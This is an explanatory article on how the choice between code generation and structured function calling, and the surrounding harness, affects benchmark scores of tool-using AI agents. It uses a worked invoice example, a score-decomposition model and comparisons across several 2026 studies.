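# Code generation and function calling in tests of tool-using AI agents: how the interface affects measured ability

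## How does an agent that writes code differ from one that calls functions?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model picks actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so it must write a request for each action, such as looking up a record, searching the web or changing a file. Developers use two main conventions for these requests. In function mode, the model names a function that a programmer has prepared and gives its arguments in a fixed structure, usually JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. In code mode, the model writes a short program, and the software runs it.

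Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the outcome. They usually attribute the score to the model, but the same model can score differently when it writes code than when it calls functions. A benchmark may therefore partly measure how well a model suits the required format. The steps the model goes through in each mode show how this happens.

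### The agent loop

Agents that write code and agents that call functions run on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt with instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user instead of another tool call.

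The prompt therefore grows with every call. Its length is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can handle in one query. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A smaller unit, the model turn, is more useful for comparing the two modes. It consists of one query and one reply.

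The harness is the software around the model in a test. It supplies the prompt and the tools, parses the model's output, executes the actions, keeps the log and enforces limits. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks and grades the results. A test needs both, and "harness" can refer to both together. The guide also says that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

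When the model writes a program, the harness normally runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited files, libraries, time and network access. An artifact is a file the agent produces while working toward its answer, such as a cleaned-up table or a cropped image. The trace is the full log of the agent's actions, their results and any artifacts.

### Five invoices in two modes

Suppose a user wants the total of five invoices, numbered 101 to 105. The harness offers one function, `get_invoice`, which takes a number and returns the whole record: customer, address, date, line items and a field named `amount`. In function mode the harness describes the function to the model with a schema, a machine-readable description of the function's name, its arguments and their types. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the schema could look like this:

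```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_invoice",
  "description": "Return one invoice as a JSON object.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"invoice_id": {"type": "integer"}},
    "required": ["invoice_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The model then writes five calls, which look like this once stripped of their identifiers:

```json
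{"name": "get_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": 101}}
{"name": "get_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": 102}}
{"name": "get_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": 103}}
{"name": "get_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": 104}}
{"name": "get_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": 105}}
```

For each call, the harness runs `get_invoice` and appends the complete record to the prompt. If the amounts are 120, 75, 240, 60 and 105, the model finds them among the addresses and line items, adds them up and writes 600. It does the addition itself because the harness has no function for it.

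In code mode the model can write this instead:

```python
total = 0
for invoice_id in [101, 102, 103, 104, 105]:
    invoice = get_invoice(invoice_id)
    total += invoice["amount"]
print(total)
```

The harness runs the script, and the Python interpreter does the looping and adding. Only the printed number goes back into the prompt, and the model reports it in its next turn.

In function mode, a model that makes one call at a time needs five turns for the calls and a sixth for the answer. Unless the developer switches the option off, OpenAI also lets a model put several calls into one reply, so that two turns are enough.

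| How the agent works | Model turns | What enters the context | What does the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function mode, one call per turn | 6 | five full records | the model |
| Function mode, five calls in one turn | 2 | five full records | the model |
| Code mode | 2 | the script and one number | the interpreter |

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documentation describes a nearly identical example, in which a loop sums revenue over five sales regions and replaces five round trips with one. Code saves those turns only if the agent would otherwise make one call at a time. If the agent can make all five calls in one reply, code saves no turns on this task, and its only remaining advantage is a shorter context. At 400 tokens a record, function mode adds 2,000 tokens of invoices to the prompt. If the agent makes the calls one by one, the harness sends the first record with five queries,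 the second with four, and so on, for a total of 15 records, or 6,000 tokens. Bolin notes that the data sent generally grows with the square of the conversation's length, though caching avoids most of the repeated computation.

Code does save turns when a program can work out later calls from the results of earlier ones. If each invoice contained the number of the next, function mode would need a turn per invoice whatever the setting, while a script could follow the chain in one run. The saving disappears when the next step takes judgement, for instance when the model has to read a customer's complaint to decide which older invoice it concerns. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* guide similarly recommends programs where code can derive the later arguments, and direct calls where each result should influence the model's next decision.

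A short context can also leave out details that matter. If invoice 103 is in another currency or carries the note "cancelled", a model in function mode has that information in its context, while the script would add the number anyway. A careful model can print a record or two before it computes anything, but that takes an extra turn, and some records will still go unread.

### Two things called code mode

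The model's script above calls `get_invoice`, a ready-made function that function mode also offers. This is code over shared functions, which vendors commonly call programmatic tool calling. In Anthropic's version, the script runs in a sandbox and pauses when it reaches a tool call. The developer's software executes the call and returns the result to the script, and the model receives nothing until the script has finished. OpenAI's version is similar but uses JavaScript, in an environment without direct network access, package installation or a general file system. Programs there can reach the outside world only through tools the developer has enabled.

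In free-form code the model writes the operations itself with general libraries. Suppose there is no `get_invoice`, and the invoices are files in the sandbox:

```python
import json

total = 0
for n in range(101, 106):
    with open(f"/data/invoices/{n}.json") as f:
        total += json.load(f)["amount"]
print(total)
```

The two scripts look alike and print the same number, but here the model had to find the folder, recognise the file format, choose a library and write the retrieval step. In exchange it can do anything the libraries allow, such as computing a median or drawing a chart, without waiting for someone to supply a function. (Both kinds go back at least to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, whose agents could call supplied tools or existing Python packages.)

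The kind of code interface a benchmark uses determines what its comparison measures. When a benchmark compares function mode with code over shared functions, both sides have the same ready-made operations but differ in notation, the ability to loop and branch, and what enters the context. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the comparison further by turning each function schema into a matching Python stub, a placeholder that returns the arguments it received and contacts no real service. A score in that set-up reflects very little beyond whether the model wrote the right calls with the right arguments in a script that runs. Even then the two sides are not quite equal, since Python has built-in addition and sorting, while a function-mode agent has those only if somebody adds them to its list of functions.

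Function mode and free-form code also differ in the operations they provide. For example, `get_invoice` might convert currencies and try again when the database is slow, while a free-form agent would have to think to do both itself. Or the user might want the median, which takes one line of Python but has no function. A gap between the two scores then combines the effects of the notation, the quality of the function library, and the model's general programming ability, and the scores alone are not enough to separate them.

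The name a paper gives its code mode is a poor guide to which kind of code the agent writes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with pictures and simulated phone apps, calls its code mode "free-form". However, the programs act on the apps through registered tools that the harness provides as Python functions, so this is code over shared functions. *Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines image work with web search, names its code mode Gen and its function mode Atm. For images, Gen is free-form code, because the model writes its own operations with libraries such as NumPy and OpenCV. The two benchmarks therefore compare different things when they compare "code" with "tools".

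### Hybrids

Few harnesses use only code or only function calls. Ma and colleagues' function mode includes a tool named `execute_code`, which runs a program in the same interpreter as their code mode. An agent in that function mode could fetch and add the invoices by passing the whole loop as the argument of one structured call. A score labelled "function mode" may therefore include some programming, and readers would need the trace to see how much.

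Wei and colleagues mix the modes in the opposite direction. Their Gen agent writes Python for image work but must search the web by function call, and its instructions forbid calling the search tools from inside the code. The agent therefore has to use two notations in one task without mixing them up. Because search works by function call in both modes, the modes differ only in how the agent does the image work.

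Coding agents blur the boundary further. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) describes a harness that has three visible functions (`execute_commands`, `image_read` and `task_complete`) and leaves all other media processing to code and command-line programs. Similarly, Bolin shows that Codex's shell tool has an ordinary function schema, with fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. Such an agent appears only to call functions, but most of its real operations are in the text it passes as an argument. Who wrote the operations and how many fit into one turn matter more for classification than the outer format.

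### What each mode demands of a model

A function-mode agent has to pick the right function from a list and supply arguments that fit its schema: the required fields, the right types, and a permitted value where the schema allows only a few. OpenAI's `strict` setting ensures that a call follows the schema, but not that its values are correct. A call can still pass 106 where the task needs 105, because both are integers. Anthropic does not support strict tools in programmatic calling, so a developer who moves a function from direct calls into scripts loses the guarantee that calls will follow the schema.

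The definitions in a long list of functions take up context before the agent has done anything. OpenAI loosely suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn. Ma and colleagues have 511 tools, so they give the agent a search tool that loads relevant ones on demand, but the agent may then fail to find the right tool. Function mode also depends on training, since OpenAI inserts the definitions into the prompt "in a syntax the model has been trained on".

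An agent that writes code needs to know more about its environment than one that calls functions. Wei and colleagues list importing libraries, handling files, recovering from errors and composing multi-step programs correctly among the added burdens. Each depends on the particular sandbox. An import works only if the library is installed and the harness permits it. File paths have to match the sandbox's folders, and an agent that edits images must also save them under names the harness can find. Variables persist between scripts in Ma and colleagues' interpreter, whereas OpenAI starts each program in a fresh environment. The Gen instructions specify `print()` for output, while OpenAI's JavaScript environment has no console and requires `text(...)`, so a script that uses the wrong method can compute the right total and return nothing.

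An agent that writes code can also fail on syntax, including the syntax of the call that wraps the code. Patel and colleagues have the model send its script inside a structured call to a shell, so the program sits within several layers of quotation marks. Some older OpenAI models wrote a literal backslash and the letter n where the script needed a line break, and their multi-line scripts failed with a syntax error. A model that fails this way may still have chosen the right functions.

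A model in code mode also has to write `invoice["amount"]` before it has seen an invoice. If the field is named `amount_due`, the script stops with an error. In function mode, the model would have read the record directly. For this reason, OpenAI lets developers declare the shape of a function's output, and advises direct calls when nobody knows that shape in advance.

Whether a mistake like this ruins the task depends on the harness. Usually the harness adds the error message to the prompt, and the agent can use another turn to repair the script. Timeouts can be handled the same way. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation, each Python cell in programmatic calling has 90 seconds to run, after which the model receives a failed result that it can respond to. Patel and colleagues end the loop after the first script and count a crash as zero correct calls, so their test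 doesn't measure how well a model repairs its own code.

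## How can the interface distort a comparison between models, and by how much?

A model whose script fails because of a misplaced backslash gets the same zero as a model that picked the wrong functions, and nobody can tell the two apart from the scores alone. More generally, a weak model tested with an interface that suits it can get the same score as a stronger model tested with one that doesn't. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and collecting more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

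*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark score as S(m, c, j), the reward that model m earns when it runs inside harness c and scorer j grades the result. A leaderboard usually fixes one harness and one scorer, and readers attribute the remaining differences in score to the models. The environment, meaning the files, databases and web pages an agent can reach, also affects the result. If a page goes offline between two runs, the second agent may fail because it lacks evidence that the first one had. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes a score to a "model-harness-environment configuration".

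### Splitting a score into its parts

Testing every model in every interface makes it possible to separate some of these influences. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give the formal version. For model m, harness h and repeated run s:

```
score    = overall mean + model effect + interface effect + interaction + run noise
y(m,h,s) = μ            + α(m)         + β(h)             + γ(m,h)      + ε(m,h,s)
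```

The model effect is a model's average score over all the interfaces minus the overall mean, and the interface effect is an interface's average score over all the models minus the same mean. The interaction is the average score for a pair of model and interface minus the sum of the overall mean, the model effect and the interface effect. Run noise is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average.

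Suppose model X scores 60 in function mode and 50 in code mode, while model Y scores 52 and 56.

| | Function mode | Code mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model Y | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| Average | 56 | 53 | 54.5 |

X's model effect is +0.5 and Y's is −0.5. Function mode has an effect of +1.5 and code mode −1.5. Without an interaction, X's score in function mode would be the overall mean plus these two effects, or 54.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 56.5. X scores 60, so the interaction is +3.5 points. It is also +3.5 for Y in code mode, and −3.5 for X in code mode and Y in function mode.

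X wins by 8 points in function mode, and Y wins by 6 in code mode. The interface effect cancels out of both gaps because it is the same for both models. Each gap is therefore the 1-point difference between the models' averages plus or minus twice the interaction (7 points), which gives 1 + 7 = 8 in function mode and 1 − 7 = −6 in code mode. With two models and two modes, the winner changes whenever twice the interaction is larger than the gap between the averages. If X were 15 points better in both modes, the gaps would be 23 and 9, so X would win in both with the same interaction.

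A shift common to all models preserves their ranking only if every model uses the same interface. If code mode lowered every model's score by 3 points, a leaderboard that mixed function-mode and code-mode scores could still put two closely matched models in the wrong order.

One run of each pair is not enough to separate the interaction from run noise. As a rough calculation, with 100 tasks and success rates near 55%, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the interaction has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the outcomes are independent. An interaction of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance, and would need about 200 tasks per pair to reach two standard errors. Giving both models the same tasks helps, since the hard tasks tend to be hard for both.

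The model effect is also an average over whichever interfaces were tested, so it doesn't measure ability alone. Adding a third interface that suits Y would raise Y's model effect without any change to Y.

### Shifts large enough to reorder models

Zhu and colleagues replaced the separate harnesses of seven agent benchmarks with a single shared one, keeping the tasks and success criteria the same. Some scores rose and others fell. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on a set of database tasks, apparently because structured calls replaced a text format that had caused many parsing failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 11 to 36 points on the three parts of τ²-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests.

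The most striking case is the retail section of the older τ-bench, where GPT-4o fell from 61.2 to 28.7 while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0 to 55.7. In the decomposition, these four scores give an interaction of 17 points and a harness effect of only 0.8 points on either side of the mean. The average over the two models changed by just 1.6 points, which would suggest that the harness hardly mattered. On the airline tasks of the same benchmark, both models gained and GPT-4o stayed ahead.

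It's impossible to know how much of the reversal came from the format of the tool calls, because the shared harness also changed the prompts and the orchestration (the logic that controls the sequence of steps). The models behind the two names may also have changed since the benchmarks published the original scores. Zhu and colleagues suggest, from reading the logs, that GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its calls or broke the expected format, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The harness itself may also have a problem, since GPT-3.5-Turbo beats GPT-4o by 27 points in it.

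Zhang and colleagues partly checked this by running GPT-4o and two Claude models on 15 of the retail tasks with the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. One uses structured tool calls. "Act" has the model write its actions as text, "react" adds written reasoning before each action, and "few-shot" supplies worked examples.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
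| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| React | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score is above 28.7% in all four, although the small sample makes the comparison loose. Its largest swing, from 0.667 to 0.400, is a difference of four tasks. When Zhang and colleagues reran one combination of model and harness with nothing changed, the score moved by two tasks, from 0.733 to 0.867. None of their tests comparing a model's best and worst harnesses found a significant difference. Much of the swing is also common to all the models, since each scores lowest with react. Sonnet leads or ties for the lead with every harness, while Haiku and GPT-4o change places by a single task. These results make it plausible that a harness can matter this much, but they are weak evidence for any particular reordering of the models.

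Wang and colleagues' medical data show a reversal with somewhat better support. On 24 browser tasks with three runs each, Gemma4-26B scored 0.11 in the Codex harness and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.00. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, Gemma4-26B scored 0.10 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.26. GPT-OSS-120B used about 0.1 million tokens per episode in Codex and 4.1 million in Claude Code, which suggests that its Codex episodes ended before it had done much. Its Claude Code score varied by about 0.09 between runs, so the size of its lead in that harness is uncertain.

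### How an interface comes to favour one model

Whole harnesses differ in dozens of ways, but Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, came closer to varying the interface alone. They asked three models to fix issues in software repositories, using six sets of tools with similar capabilities. The baseline was a plain shell. One variant added small structured functions for searching, viewing and editing files, each equivalent to a shell command. Another replaced all the tools with Python code that the agent wrote itself. The remaining three added a natural-language search tool, a log for hypotheses, or a scratchpad. Each model attempted 65 issues ten times with each set, for 11,700 attempts.

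Each model's success rate was broadly similar across the six. The models differed more in how reliably they repeated a success. Xu and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same issue all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, pass^k equals C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. An issue that an agent fixes in nine of ten attempts counts as 0.9 in the success rate, but 0.5 in pass^5 and 0.1 in pass^9.

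| Model, pass^5 | Shell only | Shell and structured functions | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.016 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.265 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.283 |

Qwen3Coder-30B scores 0.09 lower with Python than with structured functions, while Sonnet scores 0.03 lower. The effect of the interface therefore varies by model, but the three models rank in the same order in every column. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 attempts per issue for the Qwen and Kimi models, these models again scored higher with structured functions.

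The likely reason is that the weaker model had more low-level errors to remove. With only a shell, Qwen3Coder-30B made 3.11 per attempt, against 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. Structured functions cut its broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per attempt and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. When the agents wrote Python, they took up to 41.6% fewer steps and used up to 56.3% fewer tokens. A benchmark with a tight limit on turns could therefore favour code even where a looser limit would show no difference.

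An interface can also conflict with how a model usually calls tools. Wang and colleagues built a small harness that let them change one mechanism at a time. In one condition, the agent had to look up a tool through a search function and then run it through a wrapper named `tool_call`. The models found the right tool but called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. This happened to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 95 of 96 episodes on clinical calculations. It recovered, but used three times as many tokens to reach the same score. On questions about long patient histories, the same change lowered its score by 0.14. GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell on all four kinds of task, with the largest drop, 0.15, on browser tasks.

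When an interface lowers a score, the reason is often that the agent never submitted an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues measured how much answer rates differed between harnesses, and how much scores differed on the questions that agents answered in every harness. Answer rates differed by up to 0.54, and they differed more than the scores did in nine of ten pairings of a model and a task type. In eight of the ten, the scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. Total scores count missing answers as wrong, so a comparison based on them would make missing answers look like poorer medical reasoning.

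Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and traced one gap in scores to a cap on output length. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a large task set. In 34 trials, a reply hit OpenCode's cap and the trial ended because the harness didn't let the model continue. Of those trials, 33 failed. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 trials, but then prompted the model to continue. The cap affects only models that write long replies. Raising the cap on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but isn't statistically significant (p = 0.076).

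A harness can completely hide the differences between models by doing their work for them. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark that several of them had helped build. The agent has to fetch trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original harness retried failed requests, stepped through the pages of results, removed the duplicates and submitted the records. On one task, seven models submitted byte-identical data in every run. When the models had to do these steps themselves, and the scorer compared their submissions with the true records, their scores ranged from 0 to 1.

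A ready-made function that handles its own retries, as `get_invoice` might, does the same on a smaller scale. Giving the model every job also has a drawback, because the score then includes clerical work. Llama-3.3-70B obtained about 83% of the records when the harness handled the paging and wrote the file, but it submitted an empty set when it had to write out the records itself. That zero is weak evidence of how well the model deals with an unreliable service.

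### Evidence that the model matters far more

These cases show that interactions exist and that some are large. Across many models and tasks, however, the harness usually matters much less than the model. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, and divided the variance in scores among the parts of the decomposition.

| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run noise |
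|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Questions on long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Browser tasks | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and the model for more than half. These are shares of squared deviations, so a share of 12% does not mean 12 points. On the data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run noise accounted for slightly more of the variance than the model did.

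Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that the choice of model mattered even more relative to the choice of harness. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three trials of each configuration. Each model ran both in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a shell, and in its developer's own harness, such as Codex for the GPT models. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated a range of 0.451 across models, 5.2 times the range of 0.087 across harnesses.

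That ratio depends on which models were tested. The eight models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a wider spread of ability makes the model range larger regardless of the harnesses. The two ranges also describe average effects, so gains for some models can offset losses for others. Shi and colleagues report signs of this on Harbor-Index, their smaller set of 82 difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. Kimi K2.6 did better in Terminus-2, solving 8.5% compared with 6.1% in Claude Code, though that is a difference of two tasks.

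GPT-5.5 scores higher than Opus 4.8 when both run in Terminus-2 and when each runs in its developer's harness. But GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 scores below Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, so a leaderboard that compared those two scores would reverse the models' ranking. Terminus-2 has no built-in image or web tools, which explains part of the gap.

Liu and Han present the strongest challenge to the idea of large harness effects. To measure how much results vary when nothing is changed, they reran models in the same harness on the same tasks and counted "flips", tasks that an agent passed in one run and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of the tasks. Switching harnesses between Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent also flipped 13%, while switching the model flipped 26%. Overall pass rates change less,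 because flips in opposite directions largely cancel.

Of the three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single shell tool, while the other two add structured functions for files and long system prompts. Yet on the remaining tasks of the benchmark, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For individual models, eight of the twelve pairwise differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

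Liu and Han also show that a single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. They calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, while 45 tasks would reveal even a 13-point difference only about half the time. By that standard, the 15-task swings on τ-bench are too uncertain to be good evidence about any one model.

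### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging. A harness can have almost no average effect while helping one model and hurting another. On τ-bench Retail, the average effect was 0.8 points, but the interaction was 17 points. Liu and Han's own data contain a milder example. OpenCode was the weakest harness for Qwen3.8-27B on the large task set, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. With the same DeepSeek model on the large set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Most harness swaps may therefore change scores no more than a rerun would, while a few pairings of harness and model produce large and repeatable gaps.

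The choice of models matters at least as much. In Wang and colleagues' data on patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance in scores as changing the model when all five models were included. With the same harnesses and tasks but only the three models in their main comparison, the ratio rose to 1.45. No plausible interface would close the gap between the best and worst of the eight models in Shi and colleagues' main evaluation. But people often use leaderboards to choose between leading models that may be only a point or two apart, and then an interaction of a few points between model and interface decides the order.

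The interfaces compared also differ in quality. Liu and Han used mature products that all let the agent run shell commands, so a capable model could usually find some way to do the job. Zhu and colleagues compared a shared harness with benchmark packages that sometimes relied on fragile text parsing. Several of their models predated routine training for structured tool calls, but age doesn't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek-V3.2, a recent model with tool training, still lost up to 36 points in the shared harness. A poor adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can also lower scores sharply. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

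When a test compares function mode with code mode, the size of the distortion probably depends on how much changes besides the notation. If both modes offer the same operations and let the agent repair its mistakes, the distortion is more likely to be small, like the differences between mature coding harnesses. Free-form code changes much more than the notation, and clerical errors there could lower the score of a model like Qwen3Coder-30B far more than that of a stronger model.

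## Which mode does better when the tools are ordinary text functions?

When the tools take text and return text, as `get_invoice` does, agents that write code usually score as well as agents that call functions, or somewhat better. The code-writing agents also tend to use fewer tokens on tasks with many calls. But some models do much worse when they write code. In the controlled comparisons, those failures depend heavily on how the harness handles a broken script and how much information the model gets about what the functions return.

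### CodeAct and the one-call limit

Much of the case for code rests on CodeAct, a 2024 study in which Wang and colleagues tested 17 models using Python, JSON and plain text with a fixed layout as action formats. They wrote 82 tasks, called M³ToolEval, that required an agent to combine several tools to browse websites, plan trips or answer questions about finance and science. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks in Python, 53.7% in text and 52.4% in JSON, and needed about two fewer turns in Python. The claim that code raises success by "up to 20%" comes from this result and refers to percentage points.

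Some of the 12 wins mean very little, because most of the eight open models solved under 5% of the tasks in any format. CodeLlama-7B's win, for example, was four solved tasks against two. The nine closed models are better evidence. Python was best for seven of them, though Claude Instant did better in JSON (31.7% against 20.7%).

The formats also differed in how much one action could do. A Python action could loop over inputs and pass one tool's output to the next, while a JSON or text action was a single call. The harness stopped every agent after ten turns, so a JSON agent could make at most nine calls before it had to answer, and it could not complete a task that needed more. The comparison therefore changed both the notation and whether an action could combine calls.

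A second experiment in the study nearly separates them. On API-Bank, an older set of function-calling tasks, each model had to write exactly one call, so loops and combinations couldn't help. Python was now the best format for only eight of the 17 models, and the same GPT-4 scored 82.7% in JSON against 76.7% in Python. When it could combine calls, it had scored 22 points higher in Python than in JSON, so for GPT-4, at least, the permission to combine calls probably produced most of the gain. The open models did badly in JSON even on single calls. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, since those models had seen plenty of Python, while the closed ones had probably also practised JSON calls.

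### Fourteen models on BFCL

In August 2026, Patel and colleagues published a much more tightly controlled comparison, using 309 entries from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each entry contains a user's request, some available functions and the correct calls. The harness presented the functions either as JSON schemas or as Python stubs with typed arguments. A scorer lowercased all values, removed punctuation and compared them with the answer key. An entry counted as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments, so one wrong argument in any of five required calls made the whole entry wrong.

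The 14 models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which released them between November 2024 and July 2026.

| Model | Function mode (%) | Code mode (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | +6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | −26.9 |
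| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | −19.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | −24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | +10.6 |

Code matched or beat function calls for 11 of the 14 models, the result Patel and colleagues emphasise. Function calls still had the higher average across all 14, 78.6% to 77.0%, because code did much worse with the other three models. Without those three, code leads 82.3% to 78.0%.

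Most of the individual gains are small compared with the uncertainty. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 5 points on either side. Assuming each model's two scores are independent, only the gains of Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra exceed two standard errors. An entry-by-entry comparison might detect more gains, since both modes were tested on the same entries.

The reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6-Sol is well outside that uncertainty. GPT-4o leads by 9.7 points in function mode and trails by 27.8 in code mode, an interaction effect of about 9 points. Someone choosing between the two models would pick a different one depending on which column they read.

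In function mode, GPT-5 and all three GPT-5.6 models score lower than GPT-4o, so a leaderboard with only JSON calls would make it look as if OpenAI's models had become worse at using tools. The problems with GPT-4o's scripts can't explain this half of the reversal.

### Does the newline failure explain the losses?

Patel and colleagues attribute the three big losses to scripts that contained a literal backslash and n instead of line breaks. The prompt included an instruction to use real line breaks, and GPT-5-nano followed it. Patel and colleagues conclude that the prompt didn't cause the errors and that later models have closed a gap in capability.

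The dates don't fit that account very well. GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5-nano. The three smaller tests in the same study count more strongly against it. One has chains of 2 to 20 calls in which each call needs a value derived from the one before (52 entries). Another has 7 to 48 independent calls per request (32 entries). The third compares a prompt that contains only the relevant schemas with one that adds decoys to bring the total to 128 schemas (31 entries). The three models scored as follows in code mode, with function-mode scores in brackets.

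| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 55.0 (81.9) | 62.1 (81.9) | 55.0 (79.3) |
| Chains | 86.5 (92.3) | 40.4 (98.1) | 80.8 (76.9) |
| Many independent calls | 100 (100) | 90.6 (96.9) | 100 (100) |
| Relevant schemas only | 51.6 (96.8) | 51.6 (83.9) | 45.2 (80.6) |
| 128 schemas | 74.2 (90.3) | 64.5 (80.6) | 80.6 (87.1) |

According to Patel and colleagues, the mistake does the most damage on chains, because every intermediate step needs a script of several lines. But only GPT-4.1's score collapsed there, while GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better in code than with function calls. Decoy schemas also raised GPT-5.4-mini's code score from 14 correct entries out of 31 to 25, and it's hard to see how irrelevant schemas would help a model write line breaks correctly. Patel and colleagues suggest that the longer context helped the models find the right function,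 but that explanation doesn't address syntax errors.

More likely, these models can write multi-line scripts but do so unreliably, with success depending on the prompt and the exact form of the call. The study's worked examples support this. In the main test, the script sits inside quotation marks within a shell command, while in the chain example the model passes it directly to a tool named `execute_python`. If the actual runs also differed this way, the models had one fewer layer of quotation to get right in the chain scripts. This difference would not explain GPT-4.1's collapse.

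### The same GPT-4o with a chance to repair its code

On BFCL, GPT-4o had no chance to repair a broken script. *GeoJSON Agents* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o in a harness that returns the error message and lets the agent rewrite a failed script up to five times. There, GPT-4o solved 97.1% of the tasks with code and 85.7% with function calls, so a general inability to write Python doesn't explain its 55.0% on BFCL.

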